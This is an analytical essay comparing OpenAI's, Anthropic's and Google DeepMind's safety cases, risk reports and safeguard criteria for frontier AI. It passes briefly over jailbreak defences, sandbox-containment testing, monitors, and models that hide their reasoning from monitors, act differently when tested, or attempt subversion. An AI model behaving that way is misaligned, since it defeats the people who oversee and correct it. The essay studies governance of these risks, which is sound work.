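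The red team has to meet strict conditions too. Its members should be better at getting around safeguards than the average novice attacker and know at least as much about how the safeguards work. They should earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since a tester with shares could profit from a release. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through its normal patching. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping those testers but work much less well against everyone else.

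Even then, much of the evidence the argument rests on is "expert assessment". Experts judge whether the requests are realistic, how many people will try, and whether the assumptions are cautious enough. If they misjudge the number of people who will try by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is also off by a factor of ten. Clymer and colleagues call this way of estimating risk a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is generally still better than no model.

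A comparative criterion would avoid part of this problem. The number of attempts and the damage from each attack multiply every estimate equally, so neither changes the ratio between them. In the invented example, the safeguards remove about 94% of the added risk whether 20 people try or 200. OpenAI could therefore compare a protected model with a weaker, unprotected one without knowing how many people would attempt an attack, though it would still need to estimate how long they would keep trying.

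The method works best when an attacker needs many requests over several weeks. It is harder to use when there are many routes to harm, or when the harm happens too quickly for the developer to respond. It therefore suits biological weapons better than an exploit that spreads by itself through computers around the world.

The example follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, published in February 2025. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and argues that all this is enough. OpenAI's framework, issued two months later, has close counterparts to the middle steps. It is weakest on the first and last, which require the developer to say exactly what would be enough and then argue that the evidence meets that requirement.

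### Does the method suit AI?

Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. They cite the method's long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

Feakins and colleagues reply that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. If so, the method's success in other industries is weak evidence that it will work for AI. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is nearly ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they looked for problems and didn't find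 any.

This criticism applies to Safeguards Reports, which cover a "given deployment". OpenAI can mention earlier decisions, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, but it doesn't have to explain why it made them or what alternatives it rejected. The example by Clymer and colleagues has the same limitation, although its plans for after release are thorough.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI safety case that placed evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A Safeguards Report can have the same gap, because the 2025 framework doesn't require an argument linking test results to the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues add that carmakers can take detailed safety requirements from an international standard, while AI developers have no equivalent. OpenAI seems to agree that this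 is a problem, since it wrote in September 2026 that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today reported.

Other critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Someone who has to prove that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it is unsafe.

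This has happened in aviation, which has far more experience with safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Feakins and colleagues call this kind of failure "paper safety". They respond that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life, which is much the same as what Greenblatt wants. That answer is good in principle, but the British military's detailed standards and years of practice didn't prevent the Nimrod failure. A structured argument makes gaps easier to find, but this only helps if people want to find them.

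Safety engineering also can't easily supply the number that OpenAI's standard lacks. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer to AI, because its behavior is uncertain. The top claim in their example is that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the evidence for that claim was good enough, as they could with OpenAI's standard.

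### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training reached the live internet, OpenAI published its own guidelines for safety cases. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would qualify as a safety case, a standard OpenAI called its "aspirational north star".

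The safety case should cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training:** Staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and fix them. Staff also track whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also recommends that automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts from monitors.
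- **Containment:** Testers use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the systems around it, and any service the model could reach. OpenAI also wants records of what agents do that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** Monitors should catch a high share of known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

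The review process also includes steps that the 2025 framework lacked. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that once the safety case is ready, another member of the team looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk separately, and writes a "dissent report." The people responsible for the training run have to respond to the report.

Suppose the training team argues that a sandbox is secure because testers tried to break out 500 times and never succeeded. The dissenter points out that the testers used an older model, which was much worse at hacking. The team has to repeat the test with the new model or explain why the old result still counts. Under the 2025 framework, the same weakness could appear as a "notable limitation" that nobody had to address.

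Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that they include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run are also responsible for its safety case and for responding to any incident, and these responsibilities should count in their performance reviews.

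The veto is a stronger check than the SAG's review, since the SAG can only advise on a release. Several people can each stop a run, so it goes ahead only if the most cautious of them accepts it. But they all work for OpenAI, and a research leader who wants the run to go ahead is unlikely to veto it. The check therefore depends mainly on whether the head of safety or the chief scientist is willing to use the veto.

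OpenAI also included provisions for auditing the case and keeping it current. Under these provisions, the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

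In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where things stood.

### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's 2025 framework required sufficient safeguards during development only for Critical models. In its September guidelines, OpenAI goes further and says that any frontier reinforcement learning run needs a written case, whether or not anyone has found that the model has reached a capability threshold. By calling safety cases something it is working toward, OpenAI also acknowledged that its training documentation didn't yet meet that standard.

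OpenAI didn't say that its Safeguards Reports had been inadequate, or that "sufficiently minimize" needed a limit. Press accounts of the guidelines mention dissent reports, vetoes and audits, but no level of risk above which a run must stop. A safety case written under the guidelines could therefore have a much better argument than a Safeguards Report and still lack a criterion for its top claim.

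The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave the standard for releasing a model unchanged. If OpenAI releases a new chatbot with High capability in biology, the guidelines don't require a dissent report on its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI says it doesn't promise full safety cases because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. That is a fair reason to expect less certainty, but it doesn't explain why a dissent report, which would take one skilled person a little time, should apply to training but not to release.

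Another drawback of separating training from release is that decisions at one stage affect the others. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life. If training taught a model to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning, for example, the monitors would be less reliable after release. The team writing the release document might assume that the training team had dealt with this, while the training team relied on the monitors to do so.

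By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had "introduced" a safety case process, and it was requiring safety reviews between stages. These reviews could help connect the documents if reviewers at each stage have to check the assumptions made at the previous stage.

The outside assessments that began that month also add some independent judgment. OpenAI said they would complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests don't bring it out, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These look very much like the smaller claims in a safety case, but they still need a top claim about how much risk would remain if all four were true.

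OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they suggest criteria based on how well people can monitor the models. These criteria would specify part of what a company had to prove, but Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the requirement.

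## How do Anthropic and Google DeepMind justify their safeguards?

Altman and Brockman want every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of OpenAI's main competitors, already have their own ways of arguing that theirs are. Anthropic adopted Safeguards Reports six months before OpenAI did, but has since replaced them with something quite different.

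### Anthropic's Safeguards Reports

Anthropic introduced the reports in October 2024, in version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risks "below acceptable levels". For each dangerous capability, it named the set of protections a model would need. If a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon, it would need the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. OpenAI's High threshold in biology describes almost the same capability.

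If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. It would then check whether its protections were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability", and whether its security could stop attackers other than governments from stealing the model. A model open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming. For trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.

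Anthropic's "acceptable levels" is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but Anthropic also required the ASL-3 protections to be robust to persistent attempts. A tester who broke them after a week of trying could argue that they didn't meet that requirement. Under OpenAI's wording, the tester would have to argue about how much risk the jailbreak added.

Anthropic also required itself to make a "compelling case" that it hadn't overlooked any threat that posed a substantial risk. OpenAI doesn't require an argument that its list of routes to harm is complete. Anthropic had to make its case when testing a model's capabilities and again when assessing the ASL-3 protections, where it had to show that it had sufficiently mapped the ways people could misuse the released system to cause a catastrophe.

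### The ASL-3 protections

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and published a report on the decision. For biological weapons, it was concerned that many people would get access to a model without working safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, according to the change log in the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The protections therefore had to make such jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix.

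On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still has a non-binding plan from October 2024 for how the protections would do this. It describes four layers:

- **Access controls:** Vetted partners can use a model with adjusted safeguards.
- **Real-time classifiers:** AI filters check requests and answers, and update their score as the model writes each piece of an answer.
- **Slower monitoring:** A cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model.
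- **Jailbreak response:** Staff patch newly discovered jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers on them. If they can't patch one immediately, they can adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

OpenAI built a similar system for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's evidence also comes from similar sources, including red-teaming and bug bounties, so it has the same weakness. How convincing a failed search for jailbreaks is depends on how good the searchers were.

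That May, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.

Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage. If one employee put a stolen model online, everyone would have the unguarded access that Anthropic feared, and Anthropic couldn't patch the copies. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it activated the protections. OpenAI did something similar when it published its narrow reading of the misalignment rule on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic at least changed the text of its policy and recorded the change.

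### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of this system. Its old policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the world could become less safe.

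Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could help novices make biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says it can't guarantee that it will. It does commit to keeping its protections at least as robust as ASL-3.

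The new criterion is more specific than OpenAI's because it names the attackers and compares the risk with what it would be without the model. But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". In an invented example, a novice has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of making a weapon without the model and a 1 in 100,000 chance with the protected model. The novice is ten times as likely to succeed, which sounds significant, but if 20 novices try each year, the model adds only about a 1 in 5,600 yearly chance of a successful attack. A reviewer could reject the safeguards because of the ratio or accept them because the absolute risk is small.

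Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause on its own under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

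A promise that a company won't keep gives false assurance, so it's better to withdraw it openly. But people relied on Anthropic's promise because the 2024 text was clear, and the new wording gives them much less to hold the company to.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, each covering all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behavior, the protections, and how effective they are. It must also analyze the risk that remains for each threat and give an overall assessment. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said the reports would "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require a probability or set a maximum.

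Anthropic also has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which OpenAI does not ask the SAG to do. Suppose both companies have a model that would speed up vaccine research but whose safeguards leave a worrying risk of misuse. Anthropic could publish that assessment and still release the model for its benefit to vaccine research. To release it, OpenAI would have to conclude that the safeguards were sufficient, which might tempt it to judge the risk more leniently. This makes Anthropic's approach more candid, though OpenAI's is stricter if the company applies it honestly.

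OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must stay more protective than that rival and share information to prove it. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies already impose. If it relies heavily on this argument in deciding to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

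For other Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They see the internal criticism of the report and any outside feedback before they decide. Afterwards, they share the report and the internal criticism with the board and the trust. At least 200 employees can read the full report, whereas OpenAI promises its employees only a summary on request.

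Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a model that could automate its AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help novices make biological weapons.

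### When outsiders review the report

Anthropic requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to ask for a review at any time.

Anthropic's reviewers have better terms than OpenAI gave METR for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Anthropic's reviewers can't disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. Neither they nor their organizations can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve the reviewers. They see almost everything in the report and assess whether Anthropic had good reasons for each kind of redaction.

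However, the review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive has normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting" (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). They do so especially for biological weapons, because a model's ability to help with them never makes a review mandatory.

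Anthropic has shown more caution than OpenAI about misaligned models. Its old policy required it to write a case about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said the level was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That same month, OpenAI, which was also unsure what its model could do, decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards because there was no evidence that it had long-range autonomy.

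### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind calls its justification a "safety case". Its Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that when a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The case must include detailed analyses showing that the company has reduced the risks to "manageable levels".

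This comes closer than OpenAI's framework to requiring an argument, because the analyses must demonstrate how the protections reduced the risk. But "manageable" is no clearer a limit than "sufficiently minimize", and it could be weaker, since a company can manage a large risk without making it small.

In the same September 2025 update, Google DeepMind said its assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Someone therefore has to state whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which helps anyone who later investigates the decision. Flynn and colleagues don't name the person or group responsible, set a limit for acceptable risk, or promise to publish the safety cases.

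The update also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. This is sensible because such a model could do harm before the public uses it. Google DeepMind also added a capability level for manipulation. A model that was dangerously good at changing people's beliefs could therefore need a safety case at Google DeepMind but no Safeguards Report at OpenAI.

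In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it spot less extreme risks earlier. Flynn and colleagues don't say that a model at one of these lower levels needs a safety case.

### One model at three companies

Suppose each company has a new model that may be able to help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. The test results are borderline, and the company wants to release the model to the public next month.

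OpenAI would probably treat the model as High because it couldn't rule out the capability. Staff would write a Safeguards Report for the SAG, which would advise the chief executive. OpenAI would probably publish a system card with a summary of the report on the day of the release.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, so it would have to assess this one even if it fell just short of the threshold. If the model was significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic had already analyzed publicly, Anthropic would publish an analysis when it released the model. If it wasn't, readers might have to wait months for the next Risk Report. Anthropic's experts would write the assessment for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The public version of a Risk Report would show where each redaction was made.

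Google DeepMind would need to review a safety case before the release if it interpreted the borderline results as showing that the model had reached the relevant Critical Capability Level. If it decided that the model was just below that level, it could still add protections, as it says it does before models reach its thresholds, but the commitment to a safety case review wouldn't apply.

The table compares the commitments that would apply to this model. The entries for Google DeepMind come from Flynn and colleagues' announcement.

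| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm; expected but not guaranteed | Risks are at "manageable levels" |
| **Document** | Safeguards Report | Risk Report or an analysis of the individual model | Safety case |
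| **Who decides** | Chief executive, advised by the SAG | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named |
| **Do benefits count?** | Not in the SAG's assessment | Yes | Not stated |
| **Outside review of the case** | Optional | Optional, unless the trust requests it | Not stated |
| **What the public sees** | Information about the safeguards, usually in a system card | The analysis or a redacted Risk Report | No promise to publish the safety case |

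Anthropic promises to publish the most information about the remaining risk, but it no longer unconditionally requires that risk be acceptable before it releases a model. OpenAI still has a rule that forbids some releases, though it publishes less of the reasoning needed to check whether it followed that rule.

### The proposal for a shared standard

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on common limits. To keep people in control, they want developers to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would also require proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold.

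The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* points, then

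perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. One that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

Companies can measure perplexity on almost any text, so they don't have to write a new exam each time models improve. But perplexity can depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better.

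Companies can correct for this by measuring per character, but other problems would remain. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and these would have to detect the gains that perplexity misses.

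A perplexity threshold also wouldn't replace the companies' separate limits for biology or cybersecurity, because two models could predict text equally well even if only one had learned how to make a weapon.

Perplexity would determine when a company had to prove its safeguards were sufficient, but not what counted as proof. OpenAI's suggested monitoring criteria for the first threshold could be an improvement if they led to a common test and a minimum score. After Astra, OpenAI said it would accept only a limited further decline in monitoring, but it didn't specify the limit. A shared standard could require OpenAI and its competitors to specify their limits.

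Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI as saying that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Altman also said that "the details will matter a lot".

In a short comment on the post, the Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because companies that can raise a limit whenever they feel more confident may never have to stop. But a limit that moves can still delay a company until it produces the required evidence, as long as someone else decides whether the evidence is good enough.

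Hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US Congress to pass binding rules. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments, checked by government agencies or authorized independent organizations. He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use an especially advanced new model to improve the next generation.

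Amodei's plan would give outsiders the power to check a company's claims. Anthropic's own policy requires outside checks only in limited cases. A law would also address the competitive problem Anthropic cited when it weakened its commitments, at least among companies subject to US law. The law would still need a standard for the checkers to apply. If Congress required only that safeguards be "sufficient", the agencies would have to decide how much risk that allowed.
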